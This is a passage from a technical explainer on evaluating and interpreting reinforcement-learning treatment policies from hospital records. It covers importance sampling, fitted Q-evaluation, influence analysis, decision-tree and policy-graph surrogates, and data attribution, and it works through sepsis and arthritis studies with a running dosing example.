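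They also estimated the value with a model of how patients respond, fitted to the same data. Its estimates were much steadier, at around 70, but too optimistic. Discounting shrinks a reward that arrives at the end of a stay, so even a policy that saved every patient would have scored only about 50 unless it also shortened their stays. Doubly robust methods combine both approaches by using the weighted records to correct a model's estimate. With one of these methods, the learned policy seemed better than the doctors, but the advantage disappeared when the team left the model out.

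Other versions of importance sampling are designed to avoid the long product. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the steps that came before it. This helps when rewards arrive along the way, but not for a policy like the AI Clinician, whose only reward comes at the end. Another version weights states and actions by how often each policy would reach them. This doesn't always reduce the variance, and *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) derives conditions under which it does.

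### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation does not need whole trajectories that match the policy. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it to check whether a policy learned from old data would respect limits, such as keeping a car in its lane. They wrote it with costs, but it works the same way with rewards. It starts from an arbitrary function Q₀ and repeats two steps. First, it computes a target for every transition i, meaning one recorded step:

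$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}(s'_i, \pi(s'_i))$$

It then fits a new function Q_k to predict these targets from the recorded states and actions, minimizing the mean squared error. After enough rounds, the estimated value of the policy is the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the patients' initial states.

The target differs from the one in Q-learning only in the action used for the next state. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate, while fitted Q-evaluation uses π(s′), the action that the policy under evaluation would take. Using π(s′) removes the upward bias from choosing the maximum, at least within the evaluation, but the bias can return if developers evaluate the policy on the same records from which they learned it.

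The method still depends on records of the policy's actions, but the dependence is harder to see. Suppose 30 patients improve after a first dose, and the policy would then stop the drug. Only one doctor stopped it at that point, and the patient survived. Fitted Q-evaluation gives stopping a value of 1 and passes this value back to all 30 patients. The estimate therefore depends on that one patient's record, even though 30 records appear to support it.

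Because each method has its own weaknesses, some researchers report results from several. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses four: simulated stays in a learned model, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a doubly robust method. Disagreement among the four is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because they all use the same records and the doubly robust method reuses the model from fitted Q-evaluation. There is also no common standard for evaluation, and *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in health care, found it largely inconsistent across studies.

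### Removing one record at a time

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, proposed a direct way to find the records that matter: remove one and see how far the estimate moves. The influence of transition j is

$$I_j = \hat{V}_{-j} - \hat{V}$$

where V̂ is the estimate from all the data and V̂₋ⱼ is the estimate without that transition. To express the influence as a percentage, they divide its size by the size of V̂. In their experiments, they flagged every transition above 5%.

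In the hospital example, removing low-dose survivors has the following effect:

| Low-dose survivors removed | Survivors among those left | Estimated survival | Recommended dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 5 | 80% | Low |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 75% | Low |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 67% | Low |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 50% | High |

The high dose stays at 60% throughout, so the recommendation holds if two records are removed but not if three are. Removing one survivor lowers the estimate by 5 points, or about 6% of its value. Removing the one patient who died raises it to 100%, a 25% increase. Removing any one of the five records therefore changes the estimate by more than the 5% threshold, so an expert would see all five.

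The percentage change depends on how developers score the outcome. If survival counts as +100 and death as −100, as in the AI Clinician, the low dose has a value of 60 instead of 0.80. Removing one survivor lowers the value to 50, a change of 17% instead of 6% for the same patients. A 5% threshold is therefore not comparable across reward scales.

A record's influence also depends on the estimation method. With unweighted importance sampling and unchanged weights, removing one survivor cuts the estimate from 80% to 61%, while removing the patient who died raises it only to 81%. In a cancer simulation, Gottesman and colleagues found that three versions of importance sampling produced different lists of the five most influential trajectories from the same data. Experts should therefore review the records that influence the estimate developers report.

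Recomputing the estimate separately for every record would take too long on all but tiny problems. The team derived exact formulas for several kinds of importance sampling and for two simple forms of fitted Q-evaluation. In one of these, the value of an action in a state is the average target of all recorded transitions with the same action and a similar state. If m transitions contribute to an average q̂, removing one with target y changes the average by

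$$\frac{\hat{q} - y}{m - 1}$$

For a low-dose survivor this is (0.80 − 1)/(5 − 1), or −0.05, as in the table. In a longer sequence, the change also affects every earlier transition whose target used that average. A transition has a large influence if the policy would take the recorded action, few similar records exist, and the results that follow are unusually good or bad.

Someone has to decide what "similar" means. In the intensive care experiment, the team and an intensive care doctor gave blood pressure five times the weight of creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Such decisions can greatly affect the learned policy. In the 2018 paper, Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups and learned a policy from those groups. When they repeated the sorting from other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments.

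The exact formulas for fitted Q-evaluation do not cover neural networks. For these, analysts can use an approximation that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains for ordinary prediction tasks. The approximation calculates how a result responds to a tiny change in one record's weight, then extrapolates to estimate the effect of removing the record, without retraining. This extrapolation may be least accurate for the most influential records, which are the ones an expert needs to see.

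### What experts see and what they can do

If no transition's influence exceeds the threshold, the value estimate appears stable. If some do, experts judge whether each of those transitions is representative, meaning that the recorded action would usually lead from the first state to the next. If the experts reject one, the analyst can remove it and recompute the estimate, limit the result to patients whose estimates do not depend on it, or declare the estimate unreliable.

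The last possibility, which researchers can identify without an expert, is that an influential transition leads to a state where nobody in the data took the action that the policy would take next. Researchers cannot evaluate the policy with these data, but they can see from the gap which cases to collect. The check matters because the averaging method gives such a dead end a value of zero. In the intensive care experiment, rewards ranged from −1 to 0, so zero was the best possible score and missing data could make the policy look better.

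The analyst can save experts time by showing them one transition from a sequence instead of all of them. If a chain of ten unusual steps leads to a high reward, removing any one step changes the value estimate about as much as removing the whole chain. With importance sampling, experts review whole trajectories instead, and the automatic check for dead ends is not available.

Gottesman and colleagues first tried the method on simulated cancer patients. The policy gave chemotherapy for 15 months and then stopped it until month 30. Because they had a simulator, they could compare each estimate with the policy's true value:

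| Simulated data | Influential transitions | Error of the estimate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many records | None | Under 1% | Appears reliable |
| Fewer records | A sequence that ends in a dead end | 38% | Cannot be evaluated |
| Some random variation | Several, all close to the expected course | 8% | An expert would accept them |
| Extreme outliers | Several that depart sharply from the expected course | 23% | An expert would reject them |

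The conclusions fit the errors well. But the four examples were hand-picked, and in the last two the team assumed what experts would decide instead of asking them. The results show how the method should work but don't measure how often it works.

### The intensive care experiment

The second test used a practising intensive care doctor and real records of patients with acute hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure. The team learned a policy from 346 of 1,733 admissions to a Boston hospital and evaluated it on another 346, which contained 6,863 transitions. The policy recommended whatever doctors had done most often in the 50 most similar recorded states.

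Only six transitions exceeded the 5% threshold, and two of those came from the same patient. The doctor saw each transition on a chart that also showed the hours before and after it.

In one case, a patient's blood pressure fell sharply and nobody treated it. Removing this transition would have changed the estimated value by 29%. The chart showed that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and otherwise stable blood pressure. The doctor concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief drop of no clinical importance. The team replaced the reading with the most recent normal value, and the transition's influence on the estimate fell below the threshold.

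In another case, a patient's consciousness and blood pressure worsened suddenly, but the data did not show treatment until one step later. The doctor attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp. After the team moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, this transition also fell below the threshold.

The experiment shows that a review of six charts can uncover problems that a confidence interval would not reveal. Nobody knows the policy's true value, so the experiment could not test whether the corrections made the estimate more accurate. The policy also followed common practice, so most of its actions had good support in the records. A policy that departed from common practice would match fewer records, and experts would probably have more influential transitions to review.

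The first correction is also questionable, because replacing the low reading made the data less accurate if the reading was real. The doctors may have seen that the patient was fine and rightly left the drop untreated. In that case, it would be better to add the missing information to the state.

Experts could also remove good evidence because it contradicts what they expect, and that evidence may be what supports anything new in the policy. They could also make a weak policy look good by removing records of bad outcomes. In the hospital example, a reviewer who finds a reason to exclude the one low-dose patient who died raises estimated survival to 100%. It would be safer for reviewers to judge each record before they learn whether removing it raises or lowers the policy's estimated value.

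### Comparing policies on typical patients

Influence analysis picks out single records, but a reviewer may also want to know which kinds of patients the policy would treat differently from the doctors. *Case-based off-policy evaluation using prototype learning* (Matsson and Johansson, 2022) builds this comparison into importance sampling. It estimates μ, the doctors' behaviour policy, with a model that compares each patient's history with a few prototypes, which are real cases the model selects from the data during training. The closer a patient is to a prototype, the more that prototype affects the prediction of what doctors would do.

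A doctor can read the prototypes as case histories and compare what the policy and the doctors would do in each. An analyst can also divide the estimated value among them:

$$\hat{V} = \sum_j P(j)\,\hat{V}_j$$

P(j) is the share of patients who most resemble prototype j, and V̂ⱼ is the policy's estimated value for them. In the hospital example, one mild and one severe patient could serve as prototypes. Severe patients make up 10% of patients, and 61% of them survived under the doctors. Their estimated survival under the policy is 80%, so the policy's estimated gain across the hospital is 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.61), or 1.9 percentage points. All of that gain comes from the severe group, which the overall effective sample size of 345 did not show.

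Matsson and Johansson applied the method to the AI Clinician and found groups of patients for whom its first recommended treatment was rare in the data. In the conference poster *Prototype-Based Off-Policy Evaluation*, Matsson also broke a value estimate down by prototype. To limit the variance, he evaluated a mixed policy that follows the AI Clinician in the first step and the doctors after that. No type of patient benefited greatly. This finding does not rule out benefits from later steps, but it does not support the large improvement that the AI Clinician's developers had estimated.

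Prototypes simplify, and a group of similar patients may include a few whom doctors had good reason to treat differently. On the sepsis data, the prototype model predicted the doctors' treatments about as well as other models did. Matsson still suggests using a small number of prototypes to compare the policies and then, if necessary, a more flexible model to calculate the estimate. The drawback is that the prototypes then don't explain the model that produced the estimate.

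### What expert review can miss

Confounding can affect every record in the same way. If all five low-dose patients in the hospital example were already recovering, each record would look plausible to an expert, because recovering patients often survive on a low dose. Asking whether each outcome was typical would not expose the error. *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) suggests that experts also help describe how the data came about, judge how much confounding is likely, and identify where only an experiment could settle the question.

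The method can miss small errors that add up, because no single record stands out. Suppose 80 of 100 low-dose patients had survived. Removing any one of them would change the estimate by about 1% at most, so the method would flag nobody. But if 51 of the survivors did not belong in the comparison, only 29 of the remaining 49 patients, or 59%, would have survived, and the high dose would look slightly better. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate can fail in many ways their method does not detect.

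Removing one record at a time can miss a faulty record that appears twice. If no similar records exist, removing one copy leaves the average unchanged, so neither copy seems to have any influence. The method also cannot flag patients missing from the data, such as those who moved to another hospital and died there.

Removing records in groups would catch some of these errors. An analyst could leave out all the patients of one doctor, one ward or one year and recompute the estimate. If three of the four low-dose survivors had the same doctor, removing that doctor's patients would reverse the recommendation, and the analyst could ask the doctor about them. This works only if the error is concentrated in one group. If every doctor gave the low dose to recovering patients, the estimate could be wrong and still change little whichever doctor's patients were left out.

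Some researchers also ask experts to add data by estimating what would have happened if a patient had received a different treatment. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) warn in *CANDOR* that these estimates are often imperfect and can make the value estimate worse than using none. They propose doubly robust methods that better tolerate the mistakes. Expert judgment therefore needs checking too, particularly when it fills gaps in the data.

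### Later work on influence

Several works from 2025 and 2026 also measure the influence of individual records, but on training rather than on an off-policy value estimate. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) examines each round of training separately and identifies the records that helped or harmed a program that learns by trial and error. *RL-IF* (2026) addresses how a record's influence extends beyond a single round when it changes the policy and the changed policy then collects different data. This effect does not occur in offline learning because the data stay fixed.

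*CUPID* (2025) is closer to evaluation, because it estimates how each human demonstration affects the return of a robot's policy. It runs the trained policy, records its actions and returns, and calculates how much each demonstration contributed to those actions. Demonstrations that made the actions in successful runs more likely get a high score. The method suits robots that can safely repeat a task, but for a sepsis policy the necessary runs would involve real patients.

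Where such runs are impossible, developers can restrict themselves to policies they can test with the existing records. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that a new policy must stay close enough to the behaviour policy for offline evaluation to be reliable. Matsson proposes starting from a given data set and asking which policies one could evaluate with confidence. In the hospital example, a policy that always gives severe patients the low dose would not be among them.

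## Using a policy that people can read

Matsson recommends policies that existing records can test, and these can also be simple enough to read. A common readable form is the decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether blood pressure is below 65. The answers lead to an endpoint called a leaf, which gives the action. *SPOT* (2025), which presents a method for learning such trees, points out that a person can work through a small one by hand and understand each question separately.

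Developers can learn a tree directly from the records, or train a neural network first and fit a tree to its decisions. If that tree replaces the network, it needs its own evaluation. If it only describes the network, it is a surrogate, and someone has to check its fidelity to the network.

### Deriving a policy from a tree of current practice

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* learns a tree directly, in two steps. The first step is behaviour cloning, which means imitating recorded decisions. It fits a tree that predicts which treatment doctors gave. Each leaf contains patients whom doctors treated similarly and lists the share who received each treatment. In the hospital example, the tree needs only one question, whether the patient is severely ill. In the leaf for severely ill patients, 95% received the high dose and 5% the low dose.

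The second step turns this description into a policy. The simplest version gives every patient the most common treatment in their leaf, so all severe patients receive the high dose. This policy can do better than the doctors it imitates because the records combine many doctors' decisions. If differences within a leaf come from habit or chance, following the majority removes individual mistakes. Confounding undermines this argument. If the five low-dose patients were already recovering, their doctors had a reason to choose the low dose, and the policy would overtreat such patients.

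A more flexible version allows the k most common treatments in a leaf, in proportion to how often doctors gave them:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\hat{\mu}(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \,\in\, \text{top } k} \hat{\mu}(b \mid s)}$$

Here μ̂ is the tree's estimate of the doctors' behaviour, and treatments outside the top k get a probability of zero. In practice, the doctor would choose among the k options. As k grows, the policy approaches current practice. Another version selects whichever of the k most common treatments had the best average outcome in the leaf. In the hospital example with k = 2, this version again recommends the low dose, because of the same five records.

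Policies that follow the majority are easier to evaluate because many recorded decisions match them. If the policy always gives severe patients the high dose, each matching record has a weight of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The effective sample size for these patients is then 95, compared with 5 for the policy that always gives the low dose.

Chronic illness requires a change to the method, because most patients stay on the same drug from one visit to the next. A single tree would mostly separate patients by their current drug and then repeat the same questions in each branch. Matsson's team therefore used one tree to estimate the probability c that a patient switches, and another to estimate which drug a switching patient receives. If m(a) is the second tree's probability for drug a, the combined estimate is

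$$\hat{\mu}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1 - c & \text{if } a \text{ is the current drug} \\[4pt] c \, \dfrac{m(a)}{1 - m(\text{current drug})} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a patient on drug A has a 20% chance of switching, and the second tree gives A 40%, B 45% and C 15%. Excluding A and rescaling the rest gives B 75% and C 25%. The patient therefore has an 80% chance of staying on A, a 15% chance of moving to B and a 5% chance of moving to C.

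### Results for arthritis and sepsis

The team tested the method on rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic disease that inflames the joints, and on sepsis. The arthritis data covered 1,565 patients in an American registry, each followed for at least two years, and the policy chose among eight treatment options. The reward was 10 minus an index of disease activity at the next visit, where 10 is the boundary between low and moderate activity. The sepsis data covered the first 24 hours of treatment for 11,482 patients from the Boston database, and the team used the same dose combinations and reward as the AI Clinician.

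The trees predicted the doctors' decisions about as well as a recurrent neural network that used each patient's full history. On AUROC, a measure where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect prediction, the version with a separate tree for the first visit scored 94.9 for arthritis, while the network scored 91.8. For sepsis, that version scored 86.8 and the network scored 88.1.

The team then estimated the value of several policies with weighted importance sampling, repeating the procedure on 50 random divisions of the data. The averages include these:

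| Policy | Arthritis: value | Arthritis: effective sample size | Sepsis: value | Sepsis: effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −1.1 | 779.0 | 71.6 | 2,297.0 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406.1 | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| Any of the three most common | −0.5 | 639.2 | 75.1 | 628.9 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17.1 | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 | 5.3 | 89.3 | 1.7 |
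| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 | 5.7 | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The random policy shows why the estimated values must be read together with their effective sample sizes. In sepsis, its value of 97.9 would mean that about 99% of patients survive if they receive random doses, but the effective sample size is 1.6, so one or two patients largely determine this estimate. The estimate for deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, is no better supported.

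In arthritis, giving the most common treatment would lower the average disease activity index from about 11.1 to 9.3, an estimate based on about half the test patients. But the most common decision is usually to stay on the current drug, and patients tend to stay on drugs that work. Including disease activity in the state corrects for part of this. The state may omit other reasons for switching, such as side effects, in which case the policy would look better than it is because its estimate would include the good results of patients who had no reason to switch.

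The sepsis result is less certain. Values of 71.6 and 74.1 correspond to survival rates of 85.8% and 87.1%. In the middle half of the 50 repetitions, the estimate for the most common treatment ranged from 66.8 to 82.9, which includes the doctors' value. The evidence is stronger for allowing any of the three most common treatments, where the corresponding range was 73.7 to 76.6. But this policy rules out only the less common treatments, and if doctors reserve those for unusually ill patients, the estimate gives those patients too little weight.

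Doctors can also check the trees against what they know. The arthritis tree shows that patients often switch drugs after a period with no disease-modifying drug or with only a conventional one, and that more active disease makes a switch more likely. In one large group, the probability of switching is below 7%. Doctors can also see which treatment choices the majority rule leaves out. If 30% of the patients in a leaf switch drugs, the policy is to keep every patient in that leaf on their current drug, although some of the 30% may have needed the change.

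### A language model that can be evaluated

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) also starts from what doctors usually do, but its policy is a large language model, a neural network that generates text. The model reads named measurements, such as a heart rate of 74 marked as normal. Free-text advice would not provide the probabilities that importance sampling needs, so the researchers restricted the model's output to valid dose levels. This gives an exact probability for each of the 25 dose combinations.

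They trained the language model to imitate doctors and trained a separate model, called the critic, to estimate the long-term value of each action. For each decision, the system draws N = 8 suggestions from the language model. It prefers suggestions on which the critic's two internal estimates roughly agree, and recommends the one with the highest estimated value. The probability of recommending action a is

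$$F(a)^N - F^-(a)^N$$

where F(a) is the language model's total probability for a and all actions that the critic ranks below it, and F⁻(a) is the same total without a.

In the hospital example, suppose the language model makes eight suggestions for each severe patient, and each has a 5% chance of being the low dose, the same rate at which doctors gave it. If the critic ranks the low dose first, the system recommends it whenever at least one of the eight suggestions is the low dose, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The effective sample size for severe patients is then about 37, compared with 5 for a policy that always gives the low dose. Drawing suggestions from a model of doctors' behaviour therefore makes the policy easier to evaluate, but the system still uses evidence from five records to recommend the low dose nearly seven times as often as doctors did.

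On 500 test patients, the policy's estimated value was 0.881 and the doctors' was 0.667, on a scale from −1 to 1, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). At a second hospital, in Beijing, the difference was 0.058 and the interval included zero. Even the first result is uncertain, because the same estimator produced values outside the possible range for random treatment (−1.498) and for a version of the policy without the preference for agreement (1.022). The team also had to cap almost half of the probability ratios used in the weights, and they acknowledge that effective sample sizes were low.

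People can read this policy's inputs and outputs, but not the rule that connects them. A separate language model writes an explanation after the system has chosen the dose, so the explanation cannot influence the dose. It also does not show how the system chose the dose. Pei and colleagues say the explanation describes the visible evidence. When they replaced the first language model with a numerical model that imitated doctors, selection by the critic also raised the estimated value. The language model therefore added clinical wording, but there was no evidence that it led to better treatment.

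### Extracting a tree from a neural policy

VIPER is a widely used method for turning a neural policy into a tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed it to produce trees that could replace the network and that a computer could check for safety. It starts from a trained network, the teacher, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states it reaches. The first round uses the teacher, and later rounds use the latest tree.
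2. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of those states.
3. Add the answers to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Sample from the data, choosing states more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
5. Fit a new tree to the sample.

VIPER runs the tree because, as with any imitation, one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states and more mistakes. It finds those states and gets the teacher's action for each. At the end, it keeps the best tree.

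The sampling weight for a state is

$$V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s, a)$$

which is the difference between the teacher's expected return and the return after the worst available action. If every action leads to much the same result, the weight is close to zero and the tree need not spend questions on that state. Bastani and colleagues proved that simple agreement can be a bad guide. In an example they constructed, a policy that rarely disagrees with the teacher earns nothing, while one that disagrees far more often earns almost the full reward.

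VIPER was tested on a version of the video game Pong that supplies the positions of objects instead of the screen image, on a simpler game based on Pong, and on balancing a pole on a moving cart. Its trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and matched the network's perfect scores. They were about a tenth the size of trees from DAgger, an earlier method that treats all disagreements with the network alike. A tree with hundreds of nodes is still hard for a person to read, although a computer can check it.

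A hospital cannot carry out the first step, because running an unfinished tree would mean treating patients with it. Developers could query the teacher on recorded states instead, but those states resulted from the doctors' treatment. Suppose the tree withholds a drug that doctors almost always gave. Few patients in the data went without it, so developers can't tell which states the tree would lead to four hours later. The teacher can't predict those states, because it only outputs an action for a given state, and a simulator learned from the same records would have to extrapolate to them.

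VIPER's sampling weights are also less reliable offline. They depend on the teacher's Q-values, including the value of the worst action, and that action may never appear in the records. An error in its value could cause VIPER to give too much weight to the wrong patients.

### Policy graphs from recorded transitions

A tree gives one decision at a time, while a policy graph also shows what tends to happen next. Each node stands for a group of similar states in which the policy takes the same action, and arrows show how often one group leads to another. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) builds such graphs from recorded transitions, so the method does not require new trials.

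It first discards every transition in which the recorded action differs from the policy's action. It sorts the rest by action, and then splits each group on the yes-or-no feature that matters most to the estimated value of its states. The importance of a feature is

$$(q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0 \, p_1}$$

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states without and with the feature, and q₀ and q₁ are their average values. Suppose half the patients in a group have low blood pressure, with an average value of 0.5, against 0.9 for the others. The importance is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The splitting stops when no feature exceeds a chosen threshold. The method then counts how many transitions lead from each group to every other group.

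Topin and Veloso tested it on a simulated production task with 32,768 states, in which a program makes components in the right order. Even when they supplied transitions from only 10% of the states, the graph correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time. When outcomes involved chance, its predictions were less accurate for actions further in the future.

The test was easier than most offline problems because the transitions came from simulated runs that could start from any state. In the hospital example, a policy that gives severe patients the low dose matches only five of their 100 records. The method would discard the other 95 and draw an arrow from "severe, low dose" to "survived" labelled 80%. A graph built this way should show the number of records used for each arrow as well as the percentage.

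### Measuring fidelity by running the graph

In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) tested whether a graph accurately describes a policy by turning the graph into a policy and running it. They trained neural networks to balance a pole on a cart and recorded 2,000 games by each network. They described every state with ten simple statements, such as "the pole is falling left", and built a graph of what the network did in each situation. When they ran the graph as a policy, they chose the action the network had taken most often in states with the same description as the current one.

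The pole often fell. The network had learned to keep the pole leaning but stable while the cart moved, and none of the ten statements described that situation. The team added two statements for it, one for each direction. The new graph succeeded in 78.16% of games, compared with 78.65% for the networks. Running the graph exposed a gap that people might have missed by only reading its explanations.

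The graph and the network behaved differently, although their success rates were almost identical. Across games with the same starting conditions, the correlation between how far the cart moved under each was only 0.26, where 1 would mean that the games ranked in the same order under both. For the movement of the pole, it was 0.55. Climent and colleagues concluded that the graph gives a rough account of the general strategy but may not explain individual games precisely. For part of the training period, the graph outperformed the network it was supposed to describe. A surrogate can therefore earn as much reward as a policy, or more, and still describe the policy's behaviour inaccurately.

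### Why average fidelity misleads

Without an environment, developers can still compare a surrogate with the policy on recorded states. The usual measure is the share of n states in which they choose the same action:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of states with the same action}}{n}$$

Suppose the learned policy gives no drug to the 900 mild patients in the hospital example and the low dose to the 100 severe ones. Three surrogates could score as follows:

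| Surrogate | Agreement, all 1,000 patients | Agreement, 900 mild | Agreement, 100 severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All errors among severe patients | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| "Give nobody the drug" | 90% | 100% | 0% |

A surrogate that agrees with the policy in 95% of 1,000 cases is wrong in 50, and all 50 can involve severe patients. It might state that severe patients over 65 receive the high dose when the policy gives all severe patients the low dose. Doctors would then think the policy follows normal practice for half of the severe patients, and would not question the low dose it recommends for them, which is the advice that most needs checking.

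Such errors are likely when a tree must stay small. If the tree is fitted to maximize overall agreement, its few questions will go where they correct the most records, and correcting a rare group improves agreement only slightly. Surprising recommendations often concern rare situations, so a surrogate can fail to reproduce the decisions that prompted someone to ask for an explanation.

Weighting errors by how much they lower expected survival helps but doesn't solve the problem. According to the learner's estimates, choosing the high dose instead of the low dose lowers a severe patient's expected survival by 0.20. Fifty such errors lower it by a total of 10, which is only 0.01 per patient when averaged across the hospital.

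A more useful report would give agreement separately for each leaf of the surrogate, for patient groups that doctors consider important, and for all cases in which the policy departs from usual practice. In the hospital example, those cases are the 100 severe patients, and agreement of 50% on them would show that the surrogate cannot explain the policy's surprising advice. Even high agreement on these records would not establish the surrogate's fidelity in states that only the new policy would reach.

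### Whether readable policies perform worse

The main argument for readable policies is that people can read the rule that actually runs, whereas a surrogate can misdescribe it. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* gives the example of a 2017 sepsis policy that recommended lower vasopressor doses for severely ill patients than doctors gave. The reasons were hard to find because the policy was a neural network. A decision tree would at least show which measurements led to the lower dose.

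A tree also allows a more complete test for known hazards. Festor and colleagues counted dangerous decisions at recorded decision points. With a tree, a reviewer can find every leaf that a patient with a mean arterial pressure below 55 could reach and read the recommended doses. This check also covers combinations of measurements that never occurred in the data.

The usual objection is that a policy simple enough to read will perform worse. Polenciuc (2025), in *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, a bachelor's thesis, tested this on nine sets of recorded movements by simulated robots. The models learned to predict the recorded action from the state, the time and a target return, which is the total reward the policy should still try to earn. The comparison used XGBoost, which combines many trees, and averaged scores on a standard scale:

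| Model | Size limit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Small tree | 3 levels or 8 leaves | 8.0 |
| Medium tree | 5 levels or 32 leaves | 10.7 |
| Large tree | 20 levels and 1,024 leaves | 29.3 |
| Tree without a limit on leaves | 30 levels | 63.6 |
| XGBoost | 1,000 trees | 76.8 |

Trees small enough for a person to reasonably check reached only about 10% to 14% of the ensemble's score. Large single trees came closer to the ensemble, and one beat it by 79.9 to 66.0 on one data set, but they were too large for anyone to audit. Using a separate tree for each joint raised the average score for large trees to 38.1, but left several trees to read.

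These results probably overstate the loss for problems with few possible actions. Robots need finely graded movements, and a tree with 32 leaves can produce at most 32 different commands. A sepsis policy may choose among only 25 dose combinations, though it may still need many questions to decide who receives which dose.

Other evidence suggests that the performance loss depends on the task. VIPER's trees achieved perfect scores in simple games, but *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that extracted trees perform poorly when no tree can approximate the teacher well. Some of the loss may come from the extraction method. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible performance for their size. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes parts of an extracted tree in steps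 and measures performance after each one, so developers can see how much reward is lost.

Without a trustworthy simulator, developers cannot directly measure how much performance a treatment policy loses by being readable. In the sepsis comparison, choosing the most common treatment over deep Q-learning seems to reduce the value from 89.3 to 74.1. But the estimate of 89.3 has an effective sample size of 1.7, so it is not good evidence that the neural policy would save more patients. The objection to readable policies is stronger where a simulator or a safe trial can confirm that the neural policy performs better.

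### Readable rules that are wrong

A person who can follow each decision may still be unable to predict the policy's behaviour. Polenciuc's trees depended heavily on the target return. In one case, lowering the target from 0.90 to 0.85 cut the score from 113.5 to 58.6 for the same tree. The target also falls as the policy earns rewards, so the same robot position can lead to different actions at different times. A reader would need the history of rewards to explain any one action.

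Bastani and colleagues found another kind of error in their simpler version of Pong. They ran a computer check on a tree that had earned a perfect score and found a starting position from which it would lose. They fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. The check relied on an exact model of how the ball moves, and no comparable model exists for patients with sepsis.

A tree based on current practice can also turn a common mistake into a rule. In the hazard test of the AI Clinician, doctors left very low blood pressure almost untreated more than half the time. If a tree grouped all patients with such low pressure in one leaf and counted "almost no treatment" as a single option, the policy would recommend it for all of them. The rule would be easy to read and question, but the tree could not show which patients the doctors had good reason to leave untreated.

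## Tracing a recommendation to the training data

A decision tree shows which measurements lead to a recommendation, but not which patients' records led the learner to it. Data attribution is meant to identify those records, so that a doctor can open them and judge whether those patients resemble the one who needs treatment. It explains a single decision, whereas influence analysis, described earlier, finds the records behind the estimated value of a whole policy.

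### Deleting records and training again

The most direct method is to delete some records, train the policy again and see whether its recommendation changes. In the hospital example, the learner recommends the low dose for severe patients. Deleting one group of their records at a time gives these results:

| Records deleted | Number | Survival, high dose | Survival, low dose | Recommended dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
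| None | 0 | 60% | 80% | Low |
| High dose, survived | 57 | 0% | 80% | Low |
| High dose, died | 38 | 100% | 80% | High |
| Low dose, survived | 4 | 60% | 0% | High |
| Low dose, died | 1 | 60% | 100% | Low |

Two of the deletions reverse the recommendation. It depends on the four patients who survived on the low dose, but also on the 38 who died on the high dose, because without those deaths the high dose would look better.

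Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, extended this idea to problems with long sequences of decisions. They look for the smallest set of trajectories without which the policy would act differently in a given state. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so they first group the trajectories. Their method has five steps:

1. Encode the trajectories. A neural network trained on sequences turns each observation, action and reward into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The average of these vectors represents the trajectory.
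2. Cluster them. An algorithm called X-means groups trajectories with similar vectors and chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Embed the data set. The method adds up all the trajectory vectors, divides by a constant and converts the result into positive shares that sum to 1. It does the same for the data without each cluster.
4. Retrain. It trains one new policy without each cluster, using the same algorithm, settings and starting weights as before.
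5. Attribute the decision. It finds the new policies whose actions in the given state differ most from the original action. If several tie, it picks the one whose data set changed least and attributes the decision to the cluster missing from that data set.

If K is the set of tied clusters, the last step selects

$$\arg\min_{j \in K} W(\bar{d}, \bar{d}_j)$$

where d̄ represents the full data set, d̄ⱼ the data set without cluster j, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one set of shares has to move, and how far, to match the other.

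In the hospital example, the 38 deaths and the four survivors would tie. Deleting four records would probably change the data set less, so the method would select the four survivors and leave out the 38 deaths.

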